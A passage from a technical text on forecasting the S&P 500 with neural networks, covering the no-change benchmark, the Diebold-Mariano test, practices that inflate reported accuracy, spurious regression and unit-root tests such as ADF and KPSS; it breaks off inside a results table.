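The gap may have been larger for the weights themselves. Sitaula and Opitz stopped training when the validation error stopped improving, so they presumably kept the validation days, which began around March 2020, out of the data that set the weights. In that case, the network learned its weights from index levels no higher than 3,386, the February 2020 peak, and the index was above that level on every test day.

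A network with a ceiling at the old record would have missed by more than 1,800 points at the end of the test period. Nothing like that happened. If daily changes are unpredictable, a network's extra squared error is simply the mean squared distance between its forecast and the latest close. For the best network, this is

$$53.97^2 - 53.16^2 \approx 87$$

and its square root is about 9 points. The network's forecast was thus typically about 9 points away from the latest close, while the index itself moved by about 53 points a day.

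The same figure limits how much the network's forecasts can have flattened at high index levels. Even if the forecasts were right up to 4,537 points and the whole extra error came from too shallow a slope above that, they would still have risen by about 0.987 points for every point the index rose. At 6,390 points, the shortfall would have been about 24 points.

A network trained on index levels therefore does not always fail when the index drifts to new levels. The plain recurrent networks had tanh units, which limit how high or low a forecast can go, but their combined response was evidently still close to linear over this range. Sitaula and Opitz did not investigate why, nor did they break the errors down by index level, which would have been the most direct check. Early stopping may have kept the weights small, which would keep each unit in the nearly linear middle of its curve.

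These networks performed well at new index levels because their forecasts were almost equal to the latest close. The no-change forecast is exactly the latest close, and the networks' small departures from it made their forecasts slightly worse.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

A gap of 0.81 points in RMSE could be an accident of these 966 days. The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether two forecasts differ in average loss by more than chance. With squared error as the loss, it starts from the daily difference

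$$d_t = (y_t - \hat y_t^{\,\text{network}})^2 - (y_t - \hat y_t^{\,\text{no change}})^2$$

and divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\text{standard error of } \bar d}$$

The null hypothesis is that the expected difference in loss between the two forecasts is zero. A positive test statistic favours the no-change forecast, and values beyond about ±2 are significant at the 5% level. Taking the difference day by day removes most of the variation the two losses share, because both forecasts have large errors on the same turbulent days.

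For this test, Sitaula and Opitz built ensembles, which average the forecasts of several networks to partly cancel out random differences between training runs. They trained ten copies of the best recurrent network and ten of the 30-unit LSTM, each from different starting weights. The recurrent ensemble had an RMSE of 53.71 and the LSTM ensemble 53.90. These were only 0.26 and 0.16 points lower, respectively, than the RMSE of a typical member, probably because the members made nearly the same forecasts.

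| Ensemble | Average difference $\bar d$ (squared points) | DM statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | +58.5 | 1.15 | 0.250 |
| LSTM | +79.5 | 1.35 | 0.178 |

Neither ensemble differs significantly from the no-change forecast. This does not show that they are equally good, and Sitaula and Opitz point out that 966 days may be too few to detect a small difference.

The test results limit how large an improvement could have gone undetected. For the recurrent ensemble, an average difference of 58.5 and a statistic of 1.15 imply a standard error of about 51. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about −41 to +158 squared points, which corresponds to an RMSE between 52.8 and 54.6. At the lower RMSE, the ensemble would improve on the no-change forecast by 0.7%. Sitaula and Opitz also picked the two networks by their test errors, which biases the comparison in the networks' favour.

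### Why forecasts of a level look so accurate

Every forecast in the first table has a correlation of about 0.997 with the outcome, including the no-change forecast. A forecast of a trending level needs very little skill to reach such a figure. When a forecast has the same mean and spread as the outcome, the correlation is approximately

$$R \approx 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{2s^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the level over the test period. Here $s$ was roughly 720 points, because the index ranged over some 2,800 points in four years. An RMSE of 53.16 then gives 0.997, and an RMSE of 100 points, nearly twice as large, would still give 0.990. The long climb of the index makes the denominator large, and any forecast that stays near the latest close benefits from it.

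Correlation is also unaffected by errors of scale. A forecast of half the latest close has the same correlation with the outcome as the no-change forecast, but it would have missed by roughly 1,800 to 3,200 points on these test days.

For the same reason, charts can make forecasts look more accurate than they are. On a plot that covers the whole test period, an error of 53 points takes up about 2% of the height. Vaheb (2020), in *Asset Price Forecasting using Recurrent Neural Networks*, reports that an LSTM's forecasts of the Goldman Sachs share price looked almost perfect over the full test period, but a close-up of a few hundred days showed them trailing the price. The forecasts for General Electric also trailed the share price, even though they explained 97% of its variance.

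Any forecast close to the no-change forecast has this lag, whatever model produced it, although Vaheb attributed the lag to the memory of recurrent networks and thought only they had it. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend a scatter plot of outcomes against forecasts, which removes the time axis, but for a trending level the points will still lie close to the diagonal. Plotting the actual change, $y_{t+1} - y_t$, against the forecast change, $\hat y_{t+1} - y_t$, is more revealing, because a forecast helps predict the next move only if the two are related.

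*High-performance stock index trading* (Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis, 2019) reports a 99.94% correlation between an LSTM's forecasts of the S&P 500 and the actual values from January 2010 to May 2018. The forecasts had the direction of the next move right on 51.05% of days, but there was no evidence of skill at predicting direction in a statistical test.

Baek and Kim reported in 2018 that their pair of LSTMs forecast the S&P 500 with a mean absolute percentage error of 1.08% on a test period from January 2008 to July 2017. Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis calculated that the no-change forecast had an error of 0.83% over the same period, so the network's error was about 30% larger.

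Their own network scored 0.8% on those dates, too coarsely rounded to say much about a lead over 0.83%. On their main test period it scored 0.66% against 0.64% for the no-change forecast. (Their absolute errors, 11.07 points for the network and 20.02 for the no-change forecast, suggest the opposite. But 0.64% of an index that averaged about 1,800 is less than 12 points, so the two figures probably refer to different versions of the index.)

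Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis object to judging forecasts by such errors, since a forecast of no change gives a trader no reason to buy or sell. In their example, a price goes from 101 to 100, 98 and 101. The forecasts 95, 92 and 105 have an MAE of 5 but get every direction right, while 102, 101 and 97 have an MAE of 3 and get every direction wrong. The forecast with larger errors can be more profitable. They report that their own trading rule earned 340% on the S&P 500, compared with 136% from buying and holding, before transaction costs and with larger swings in value. Profit is a legitimate criterion, but it depends on the trading rule as well as the forecasts, and a low error on the index level is still not evidence of forecasting skill.

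### Three practices that lower reported errors

Many papers report large gains from networks on this task. Sitaula and Opitz attribute these gains to smoothing the test data, leaving out the no-change forecast, and reporting only the best of several runs.

Smoothing is usually done by wavelet denoising, which splits a series into slow and fast fluctuations and removes the small fast ones. Training a network on smoothed values is legitimate if the test still uses real prices. When a researcher smooths the test data as well, the error measures how far the forecasts are from the smoothed values instead of the real prices. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that this lowers the RMSE by 10 to 20 points without improving the forecasts.

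A simpler smoother makes it easy to see where such a gain comes from. Suppose that the index is a random walk with daily shocks $e_t$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, and that each test value is the average of three neighbouring closes. The target for tomorrow is then

$$\frac{y_t + y_{t+1} + y_{t+2}}{3} = y_t + \frac{2e_{t+1} + e_{t+2}}{3}$$

A forecast equal to today's close now has an error with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{5}/3$, or about $0.75\sigma$. An RMSE of 53.16 points drops to about 40, even though the forecast has not changed, because the averaging removes part of tomorrow's shock from the value being forecast.

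Smoothing the inputs in the same way makes the problem worse, because today's smoothed value already includes tomorrow's close. The no-change forecast on the smoothed series has errors of only $\sigma/\sqrt{3}$, or about 31 points, but nobody could have made it in real time. Hewamalage and colleagues count this as leakage too.

In the results above, the best LSTM beats the Lasso and every single-layer recurrent network. A paper that compared only those models, and left out the no-change forecast, could present the LSTM as a success.

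Reporting only the best run overstates a network's accuracy, because some runs do better by chance. If the errors from 30 runs follow a normal distribution, the lowest will on average be about two standard deviations below the mean. For the 30-unit LSTM, with a mean of 54.06 and a standard deviation of 0.56, that would be about 52.9, just better than the no-change forecast. Similarly, all six single-layer recurrent networks had average errors above 56 points, but the best of their 180 runs reached 52.99. That run, like Kamalov and colleagues' best network, can be identified only from the test results. Sitaula and Opitz put the usual effect of such selection at 1 to 3 points.

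They estimate that all three habits together could turn an honest RMSE of about 55 points into a reported 34. This is a rough calculation, not a measurement, because the paper has no table of networks trained and tested on smoothed data. The reduction of about 21 points is also near the high end of their estimates for the separate effects, which add up to between 11 and 23 points. The study's measured results come from real closes, on which the networks did worse than the no-change forecast.

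### Spurious regression

The five economic inputs could have given the networks information that past prices lack. Sitaula and Opitz chose them because Bhandari and colleagues had reported in 2022 that they improved forecasts of the index. But interest rates, unemployment and consumer sentiment change slowly and sometimes move in one direction for years, as does the index. Two such series can appear closely related over a long period even when they are unrelated, which statisticians call spurious regression.

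Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. A standard test of whether the slope is zero should wrongly indicate a relation in 5% of such cases, but it did so in about three quarters. The $t$-statistic, the estimated slope divided by its standard error, averaged 4.5 in absolute value instead of the expected 0.8. Keeping false findings to 5% would have required a threshold of about 11.2 instead of the usual 2.

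Adding more unrelated series made things worse. These are their results from 100 simulations each, for an overall test of whether the explanatory series have any effect:

| Data | False findings with one explanatory series | False findings with five |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of random walks | 76% | 96% |
| Changes of the same series | 8% | 6% |

With five explanatory series in levels, the regressions appeared to explain 59% of the variance on average, although the true share was zero. The standard test works roughly as intended on the changes of a random walk, because those changes are independent.

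When the series are in levels, a long training period can make a meaningless relation look certain. *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics* (Phillips, 1985) shows that, in large samples, the $t$-statistic grows with the square root of the number of observations instead of settling down. At that rate, a typical value of 4.5 at 50 observations becomes about 39 at 3,840 trading days.

Such a relation breaks down in later data because nothing holds the two series together. Suppose that $y$ and $x$ are independent random walks with steps of standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the regression produced the forecast $a + bx$. Each day after training adds a new, unrelated step to both series, so the gap between $y$ and $a + bx$ is itself a random walk. After $k$ days, it has moved by a typical amount of

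$$\sigma\sqrt{(1+b^2)k}$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $k = 250$, about one trading year, the gap has moved by around 18 times a typical daily step. The no-change forecast for the next day still has a typical error of one daily step.

The federal funds rate shows how a pattern in levels can mislead. It was above 5% in 2006 and 2007, when the index stood between about 1,200 and 1,600 points, and close to zero in 2020 and 2021, when the index reached its highest training levels. A model could have learned that low rates go with a high index. During the test period the rate rose above 5% again, and it was still above 5% when the index first closed above 5,000 in February 2024. No model in the study had been trained on high rates together with a high index.

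Sitaula and Opitz's models had some protection against false relations, because the latest close was among their inputs. A model that starts from the latest close needs the economic series only for a small correction, so a false relation cannot pull the forecast arbitrarily far from the index. Granger and Newbold expected this remedy to reduce the problem but doubted that it would eliminate it. The Lasso's RMSE of 54.63 implies that its forecasts were typically about 13 points away from the latest close, and these adjustments made it less accurate than the no-change forecast. Sitaula and Opitz suggest that the noise from estimating coefficients for the other eight inputs outweighed any information in them. They did not repeat the experiment without the economic series, so it is unclear how much of the loss of accuracy those inputs caused.

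Granger and Newbold recommended differencing every variable that appears highly autocorrelated. Their example came from a 1971 study of British data for 1947 to 1962, which related consumption to the money stock and to autonomous expenditure, the part of spending that does not depend on income. The regression appeared to explain 99% of the variance when run on levels, but it explained none when run on changes. They did not think differencing would solve every problem, and they suggested building models in both levels and changes before interpreting either.

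## Testing a stock index for a unit root

Granger and Newbold recommended differencing variables that look highly autocorrelated, but autocorrelations alone cannot distinguish a unit root from a slow return to trend. According to the survey chapter *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends*, economists in the 1960s and 1970s mostly modelled changes rather than levels, based on such informal checks. In 1982 Nelson and Plosser replaced these checks with a formal test that Dickey and Fuller had published in 1979. Researchers now often use its extended version, the Augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test, to justify training networks on returns.

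The test's null hypothesis is that the series has a unit root, which makes shocks permanent. *Random walk* (2017), a worked example in R, applies the test to the logarithm of 14,462 daily values of the S&P 500, from 3 January 1950 to 16 April 2008. The index rose from about 17 to about 1,365 over that time.

### The regression

The test starts from the trend-stationary model, $y_t = a + bt + u_t$ with $u_t = \phi u_{t-1} + e_t$. Substituting for $u_t$ and subtracting $y_{t-1}$ from both sides gives

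$$\Delta y_t = b + \delta\,\big[y_{t-1} - a - b(t-1)\big] + e_t, \qquad \delta = \phi - 1$$

The term in brackets is yesterday's distance from the trend line. If $\delta = -0.01$ and the log index was 0.10 above the line, today's expected change is 0.001 lower than if the index had been on the line. With a unit root, $\phi = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, so the term drops out and leaves a random walk with drift. The test therefore checks whether the level of the index helps predict its next change.

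The researcher doesn't know $a$ and $b$, so the regression in practice has a free coefficient for each term:

$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \gamma t + \delta y_{t-1} + \omega_1 \Delta y_{t-1} + \dots + \omega_p \Delta y_{t-p} + e_t$$

The constant $\alpha$ allows for average growth, or for a mean other than zero. Without the optional trend term $\gamma t$, the alternative to a unit root is a series that returns to a fixed value, which no steadily rising index does. Including the term changes the alternative to a series that returns to a sloping line. For monthly log levels of the S&P 500 from 1959 to 2019, the regression with only a constant gives an estimate of $\delta$ slightly above zero. Adding the trend changes the estimate to −0.0104, which would mean that half of any gap from the line disappears in roughly five years.

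The test is called "augmented" because it includes the lagged changes. Its critical values assume that the errors $e_t$ are uncorrelated, and the lagged changes account for any short-run pattern in the series that would otherwise make the errors correlated. With too few lags, the test can reject a unit root too often when the series has one, while unnecessary lags make it less likely to detect that a series has no unit root.

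A researcher can choose the number of lags by starting from a generous maximum and dropping the longest lag until the last one is significant, or by minimising an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients. *Random walk* uses 15 lags, based on the partial autocorrelations of the daily changes (the correlation at each lag after removing the effect of shorter lags). The choice made little difference for this series, since the test statistic was −1.998 with 15 lags and −2.018 with 2 lags.

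The choice matters much more when changes have strong negative autocorrelation. For example, a random walk with tiny steps plus a lot of white noise has a unit root, but over a moderate sample it looks like white noise. *A Characterization of the M-tests Under Nearly Integrated Nearly White Noise* (2026) reviews evidence that many unit-root tests become unreliable in such cases and that their results depend heavily on the number of lags. Daily changes in a stock index have little autocorrelation, so this problem is less serious for an index than for a series such as inflation.

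### The Dickey-Fuller critical values

The test statistic is the estimate of $\delta$ divided by its standard error. In an ordinary regression, a one-sided test at the 5% level would reject the null hypothesis for values below about −1.64. With a unit root, the statistic does not follow the normal distribution, even in large samples. The correct critical values are about −2.86 if the regression includes a constant and −3.41 if it includes a constant and a trend. For 100 observations, they are −2.89 and −3.45.

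The test statistic's distribution shifts because the regression estimates the average from the same data it tests. A random walk has no level to return to, but any finite stretch of it has an average, and the path must have fallen from its highest point unless it ends there. In hindsight, the series therefore seems to have been pulled towards its average. A fitted trend line follows the path even more closely, so the critical value has to be stricter still.

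The chapter *Time Series Models* in Manzan's online textbook measures the effect by simulating 1,000 random walks with a small drift, each 100 values long, and running the regression with a constant on each. With the threshold of −2.86, the test rejected the unit root in 4.9% of cases, close to the intended 5%. With the ordinary threshold, about −1.67 for this sample size, it rejected the unit root in 39% of cases, although every series had one.

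### Results for log levels and returns

For the log S&P 500 from 1950 to 2008, the test statistic is −1.998, well above the critical value of −3.41, so the test does not reject a unit root. The p-value of 0.602 means that if the log index had a unit root, a statistic this low or lower would occur about 60% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that a unit root exists.

*Time Series Models* applies the version with a constant and a trend to both the log levels and the returns of the S&P 500, over about ten years to 2017:

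| Series | ADF statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly log level | −3.19 | 0.093 |
| Monthly return | −4.03 | 0.010 |
| Daily log level | −2.21 | 0.491 |
| Daily return | −14.18 | 0.01 or less |

At the 5% level, the test rejects a unit root in the returns but not in the log levels. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) found the same pattern in two individual shares, PepsiCo and Coca-Cola, from 2013 to 2018, with test statistics of about −1.5 and −1.7 for log prices and −36.5 and −36.6 for log returns.

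These large negative statistics mostly reflect the length of the sample, and a series of unpredictable noise would produce them too. If returns are white noise, yesterday's return has no effect on today's, so $\phi = 0$ and $\delta = -1$. The standard error with $T$ observations is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the statistic is about $-\sqrt{T}$, or −37 for 1,400 days. With $p$ lagged changes, the statistic is about $-\sqrt{T/(p+1)}$. For some 2,600 daily returns and 13 lags, the default in the software that *Time Series Models* uses, this formula gives −13.6, close to the −14.18 in the table.

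The results for log levels are also easy to over-interpret. Failing to reject the null does not establish a unit root, because it can happen either when the null is true or when the sample is too uninformative to provide strong evidence against it. Verma and colleagues obtained statistics of −1.37 with a constant and −1.38 with a trend for their bond index, and concluded from these that the series is integrated of order one, meaning that it has a unit root and its changes are stationary. Hu and colleagues made the same mistake more generally when they wrote that a failure to reject the null indicates non-stationarity.

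### Slow returns to trend

A near-unit root is a coefficient $\phi$ slightly below 1. With $\phi = 0.99$ shocks do fade, but the half-life is

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.99} \approx 69 \text{ periods}$$

The half-life of a shock is about three months if the periods are trading days and nearly six years if they are months. When shocks fade this slowly, the test has low power, meaning a low probability of rejecting a false null, unless the sample covers many half-lives.

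Stock (1991), in *Confidence intervals for the largest autoregressive root in U.S. macroeconomic time series*, showed that in large samples the distribution of the statistic depends on the product

$$c = T(\phi - 1)$$

With 500 observations and $\phi = 0.99$, $c$ is −5. The median test statistic is then −2.06 with a constant and −2.45 with a trend. Rejecting a unit root requires values below −2.86 and −3.41 respectively, so the test fails to reject in more than half of all samples. With a constant, the median reaches −3.0 only when $c$ is about −15, which requires nearly 1,500 observations at this value of $\phi$.

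In *Standing on the Shoulders of Machine Learning* (2021), Cornwall, Chen and Sauley measured the power of nine tests on 75,000 simulated series of 60 to 600 values. About half the series had a unit root, and the rest had $\phi$ between 0.9 and 0.9999. The ADF test correctly failed to reject the unit root in 98% of the series that had one, but it rejected the unit root in only 55% of the series that did not. The best of the nine tests rejected it in 56%.

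Nelson and Plosser tested 14 US series for a unit root, including stock prices. The stock data were 100 annual values of the S&P 500 and its predecessors, ending in 1970. With a trend included in the test, the statistic for stock prices was −2.12, above the critical value of about −3.45, so they could not reject a unit root. They could reject one only for the unemployment rate.

Stock reanalyzed these data to find which values of $\phi$ were compatible with each test result. For stock prices, the 90% confidence interval ran from 0.873 to 1.039. At the lower end, half of a shock disappears in about five years; at 1 the shock is permanent, and above 1 it grows. When Stock used five lagged changes instead of two, the statistic rose to −1.06 and the interval became 0.982 to 1.048, with a half-life of 38 years at the lower end.

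Rudebusch reached a similar conclusion in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series: a re-examination*. He fitted trend-stationary and difference-stationary models to Nelson and Plosser's data, then simulated from both. For many of the series, the two models differ greatly in how long shocks persist, but unit root tests cannot tell them apart.

Switching from annual to daily data helps very little, because it multiplies $T$ by about 250 and divides $\phi - 1$ by about the same number, leaving $c$ unchanged. Stock makes this argument for quarterly and annual data, using a close relative of the ADF statistic. A longer span of years does help, because it gives the series more chances to return to its trend. In the table above, about 2,600 daily levels produced weaker evidence against a unit root than the monthly levels from the same ten years, though the difference may be partly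 due to the choice of lags.

For the daily S&P 500 series from 1950 to 2008, the test statistic is −1.998. Interpolating between Stock's published intervals gives a range of compatible values for $c$ from about −11 to +4. With 14,462 days of data, the lowest plausible $\phi$ is $1 - 11/14{,}462$, or about 0.9992, which corresponds to a half-life of roughly 900 trading days. The 58 years of data therefore rule out a return to trend with a half-life of a few months, but not one with a half-life of about four years.

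For next-day forecasts, this uncertainty hardly matters. Suppose that the log index returns to a known line with $\phi = 0.99$ a day, faster than the data allow, and that a forecaster knows the line and the coefficient exactly. The ratio of the no-change forecast's mean squared error to this ideal forecaster's, $h$ days ahead and leaving aside the slope of the line, is

$$\frac{2}{1 + \phi^h}$$

One day ahead, the no-change forecast's RMSE is only 0.25% higher than that of a forecast that accounts for the pull towards trend. The gap is about 5% at 20 days and 36% at 250. If deviations from trend have a half-life of 900 days, the one-day gap shrinks to about 0.02%. Even if a weak pull towards trend exists, no network will gain much from it at short horizons.

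### Breaks in the trend

A trend-stationary series can also be mistaken for one with a unit root if its trend line shifts. Suppose an index fluctuates closely around a rising line, drops by 40% in one crash, and then fluctuates around a lower parallel line. The regression fits only one straight line, so the index will lie on one side of it for years at a time, which looks like a very slow return to trend or none.

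Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, proved that standard tests cannot reject a unit root when a series is stationary around a broken trend, however long the sample is. Perron derived tests that allow for one break and applied them to Nelson and Plosser's data, placing the break at the 1929 crash. These tests rejected the unit root for 11 of the 14 series, including stock prices. In Perron's interpretation, most shocks to the US economy fade, and only the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil price shock had lasting effects.

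Critics objected that Perron already knew about the crash when he chose the break date, since choosing a date to suit the data improves the trend line's fit. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash* (1990), instead searched over all possible dates and used stricter critical values to allow for the search. They found weaker evidence against a unit root than Perron had for many of the series, but stronger evidence against one for several others.

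The extra flexibility also reduces power. In simulations by Cornwall and colleagues, which contained no breaks, the Zivot-Andrews test identified only 31% of the series without a unit root, compared with 55% for the ADF test.

Even if Perron is right about stock prices, his result helps forecasters less than it appears to, because a model that predicts a return to a trend line forecasts badly after each new break until someone recognises the change.

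### KPSS and the reversed null

Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin proposed a test in 1992, now known by their initials as KPSS, whose null hypothesis is that the series is stationary, or stationary around a trend. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out the model behind it, which splits the series into three parts:

$$y_t = d_t + r_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $d_t$ is a constant or a trend line, $r_t$ is a random walk and $\varepsilon_t$ is a stationary disturbance. Under the null hypothesis, the steps of $r_t$ have zero variance, so $r_t$ is constant.

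To compute the statistic, the researcher subtracts the fitted constant or line and adds up the residuals from the start of the sample to each date $t$. Calling that running total $S_t$, the statistic is

$$\text{KPSS} = \frac{S_1^2 + S_2^2 + \dots + S_T^2}{T^2\,\hat\sigma^2}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the variance of the residuals, including the effect of their autocorrelation. If the series is stationary, positive and negative residuals soon cancel and the running totals stay fairly small. If it contains a random walk, long runs of residuals have the same sign and the totals become very large. The test rejects stationarity at the 5% level when the statistic is above 0.463 for a constant or 0.146 for a trend.

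Running both tests gives four possible outcomes:

| ADF (null: unit root) | KPSS (null: stationary) | Reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Does not reject | The data fit a stationary series better |
| Does not reject | Rejects | The data fit a unit root, or a coefficient close to 1 |
| Does not reject | Does not reject | The sample is too uninformative to decide |
| Rejects | Rejects | Neither simple model fits; a break or a poor choice of settings may be responsible |

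The second outcome is weaker evidence for a unit root than it appears, because KPSS is also unreliable for near-unit roots. In simulations for *Testing for unit roots based on sample autocovariances* (2020), KPSS wrongly rejected stationarity at least 46.7% of the time when the coefficient was 0.9. Cornwall and colleagues generated series that were often even more persistent, and KPSS classified 75% of the generated series without a unit root as having one. Both tests could thus easily indicate a unit root when the coefficient is 0.99.

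KPSS also requires a bandwidth, which determines how many autocorrelations go into $\hat\sigma^2$. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* reports that KPSS results can change with the bandwidth, just as ADF results can change with the number of lags, and recommends treating the two tests as complementary diagnostics. When they disagree, a researcher can check for breaks and try other bandwidths and lag lengths, but should not just keep whichever result supports the preferred model.

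### Neural networks trained to detect unit roots

Researchers have also tried to replace the fixed statistic with a trained classifier. In *Testing for Unit Roots Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Ekanayake and Samaranayake trained small networks on 120,000 simulated series, half of them with a unit root. They subtracted the mean from each series and divided by the largest absolute value, then gave the network every value at once. Without this rescaling, the network could have identified unit-root series by their larger variance alone.

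They weighted the training loss so that the networks would wrongly reject a true unit root about 5% of the time. These are the rejection rates on new simulated series with uncorrelated shocks:

| Series length | Network, $\phi = 0.95$ | ADF, $\phi = 0.95$ | Network, $\phi = 1$ | ADF, $\phi = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.6% | 12.5% | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 33.7% | 17.3% | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| 250 | 64.8% | 38.5% | 5.7% | 5.0% |

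When a series had no unit root, the networks recognized this far more often than the ADF test did. With series of 50 values, some of that advantage came from rejecting too readily, since the networks also rejected a unit root in nearly 10% of the series that had one. With 250 values, the networks and the ADF test had almost the same rate of false rejection, so the advantage was real for these simulated series.

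Ekanayake and Samaranayake found that one or more sudden spikes in an otherwise stationary series could make a network classify it as having a unit root. The training series had normally distributed shocks, whereas real financial data contain extreme moves that would be very rare under a normal distribution.

Cornwall and colleagues trained random forests and boosted trees, which combine many simple decision rules, on the results of several unit-root tests and on features of each series. Accuracy was 17 percentage points higher than with the best single test. Most of the gain came from series without a unit root, for which the rate of correct answers rose by 36 points. However, the classifiers were trained on 350,000 series generated in the same way as the series they were tested on. Nobody can label real stock indices as having or lacking a unit root for such training, because the true coefficient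 is unknown.

### Unit roots and random walks

An index can have a unit root without being a random walk. A unit root requires only that shocks have permanent effects. A random walk in the strict sense also requires independent changes, so that past changes contain no information about future ones.

Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, tested the stricter condition with variance ratios. If returns are uncorrelated, the variance of a $q$-week return is $q$ times the variance of a one-week return. The variance ratio

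$$\text{VR}(q) = \frac{\text{Var}(r_t + r_{t-1} + \dots + r_{t-q+1})}{q\,\text{Var}(r_t)}$$

is then 1 for every $q$. For two weeks it equals 1 plus the correlation between neighbouring weekly returns.

Lo and MacKinlay used US returns for 1,216 weeks from 1962 to 1985. The two-week variance ratio was 1.30 for an index that weights companies equally and 1.08 for one that weights them by market value. Both ratios were significantly above 1 in a version of the test that allows the variance of returns to change over time, so Lo and MacKinlay rejected the random walk for both indices.

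Correlation between successive returns is compatible with a unit root. Suppose that each weekly log return equals 0.3 times the previous one plus a new shock. A shock of 1% raises the index by 1% in the first week, a further 0.3% in the second and 0.09% in the third, and the total rise approaches about 1.43% and is permanent. In the ADF regression, the lagged changes account for the correlation of 0.3, and the coefficient on the lagged level is still zero.

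The variance ratio is also more relevant to the no-change forecast, because it measures whether past changes help to predict the next one. With a correlation of 0.30, a simple linear forecast would lower the RMSE by 4.6%. Some of that correlation arises because small companies' shares trade rarely, so their last recorded prices are out of date. Lo and MacKinlay argued that this could not explain all of it. For the value-weighted index, which is closer to the S&P 500, the correlation is 0.08 and the forecast would lower the RMSE by only 0.3%.

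*Detecting relevant deviations from the white noise assumption for non-stationary time series* (2024) examined 5,054 daily S&P 500 returns from 1980 to 1999. A standard test rejected white noise, with p-values well below 0.01 when it covered up to 100 lags. The paper then tested whether autocorrelations exceeded a chosen size and could confirm this only for sizes below 0.029, so it concluded that the returns are very close to white noise. With enough data, a test can detect a departure from a random walk that is too small to matter to a forecaster. A one-day correlation of 0.03, for example, would reduce the RMSE by about 0.05%, which is 0.02 points on the no-change forecast's RMSE of 53.16 in Sitaula and Opitz's S&P 500 experiment.

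### From a test result to a forecasting method

Rejecting a unit root in returns does not show that their variance is constant or that the next return is predictable. The ten years in the table of S&P 500 results include the 2008 crisis, when daily moves were much larger than in calm years, and the test still rejected a unit root in returns. The test also easily rejects a unit root in white noise, which is stationary but completely unpredictable.

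The statistic is also a poor measure of how stationary a series is, because it depends on the length of the series. Hu and colleagues use it this way for their benchmark, treating more negative values as more stationary, and report values between −12.35 and −16.25 for four groups of stocks. In a test without lagged changes, white noise would give about −16 over 250 days and −32 over 1,000, although the two series are equally stationary.

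Even if a test rejects a unit root in log levels, training a network on them may still be unsafe. If the test includes a trend, rejection favours a series that returns to a rising line. Such a series also climbs above its training range, so the network would still face unfamiliar inputs unless the forecaster removed the trend first.

A forecaster who cannot reject a unit root must still decide whether to assume one. Cornwall and colleagues quote the conventional wisdom, "When in doubt, assume a unit root", and add that it may or may not suit the context. For short-horizon forecasts of an index it is a sensible starting point, because a forecast that starts from the latest level loses little accuracy if the true coefficient is 0.99, while one that returns to an old trend line can have a large and growing error if the coefficient is 1. The forecaster still has to compare out-of-sample forecasts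 to find out whether differencing lowers a network's error.

The ADF statistic depends only on the series and the test's settings, so it is the same for every network trained on that series. Kamalov and colleagues' networks were all trained on the same S&P 500 levels, yet they had very different test errors.

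## Networks given raw, detrended and differenced data

In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers disagreed about whether neural networks need differenced or detrended data. Networks are universal approximators, which means that with enough hidden units they can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded range, so some researchers concluded that a network should find a trend by itself. The survey *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) lists Gorr among them and reports that Sharda and Patil found that networks could detect seasonal patterns unaided in about 100 series. According to another review, *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019), Balkin and Ord in 2000 considered differencing unnecessary for networks but thought that taking logarithms might help. But Faraway, and later Zhang and Qi, got better forecasts when they removed trend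 and seasonality first.

The argument from universal approximation is incomplete because the guarantee covers only a bounded range of inputs, and a trending series leaves that range. In *Trend Time–Series Modeling and Forecasting With Neural Networks*, Qi and Zhang (2008) also pointed out that the available theory of network estimation assumed stationary data. They therefore investigated the question with a large simulation, an early version of which they had presented at a conference (Qi and Zhang, 2003).

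### Eight processes and four treatments

The advantage of simulated data is that the experimenter knows the true trend. Qi and Zhang simulated eight processes. Three were deterministic trends with temporary disturbances: a straight line, a curve and a line with a break. Three were the corresponding stochastic trends, in which shocks are permanent. The last two were near-unit-root processes with $\phi = 0.99$ and $\phi = 0.97$. Qi and Zhang based some of the parameters on a trend line fitted to the logarithm of quarterly US real gross national product (GNP).

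From each process they generated 100 series of 250 values, using the first 200 for training, the next 25 for validation and the last 25 for testing. They then gave each series to networks in four forms:

| Treatment | Network's input | Forecast of the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Latest 1 to 5 levels | Network's output |
| Time index | The period number $t$ alone | Network's output |
| Detrending | Latest 1 to 5 residuals from a fitted straight line | Line plus network's output |
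| Differencing | Latest 1 to 5 changes | Latest level plus network's output |

Because they converted all forecasts back to the original scale, RMSE and MAE are directly comparable across the four treatments.

The networks had one hidden layer of one to five sigmoid units and an output unit that imposed no limit of its own. For three of the treatments, Qi and Zhang trained all 25 combinations of inputs and hidden units and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The treatment that used the time index had only five candidates because the index is a single input. The largest network had 36 weights, compared with about 20,000 in the best recurrent network in Sitaula and Opitz's S&P 500 study.

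The test also required fairly little extrapolation. If a series rises in a straight line for 200 training periods and then 50 more, it ends above its training maximum by 25% of the training range. In Kamalov and colleagues' experiment, the S&P 500 peaked above its training maximum by 144% of the training range.

### The rankings

Qi and Zhang compared the treatments' average test errors with Tukey's test, which checks every pair of treatments while limiting the overall risk of a false finding. RMSE and MAE gave the same order for every process:

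| Process | Best treatment | Its lead | Worst treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear deterministic trend | Detrending | Significant | Raw data |
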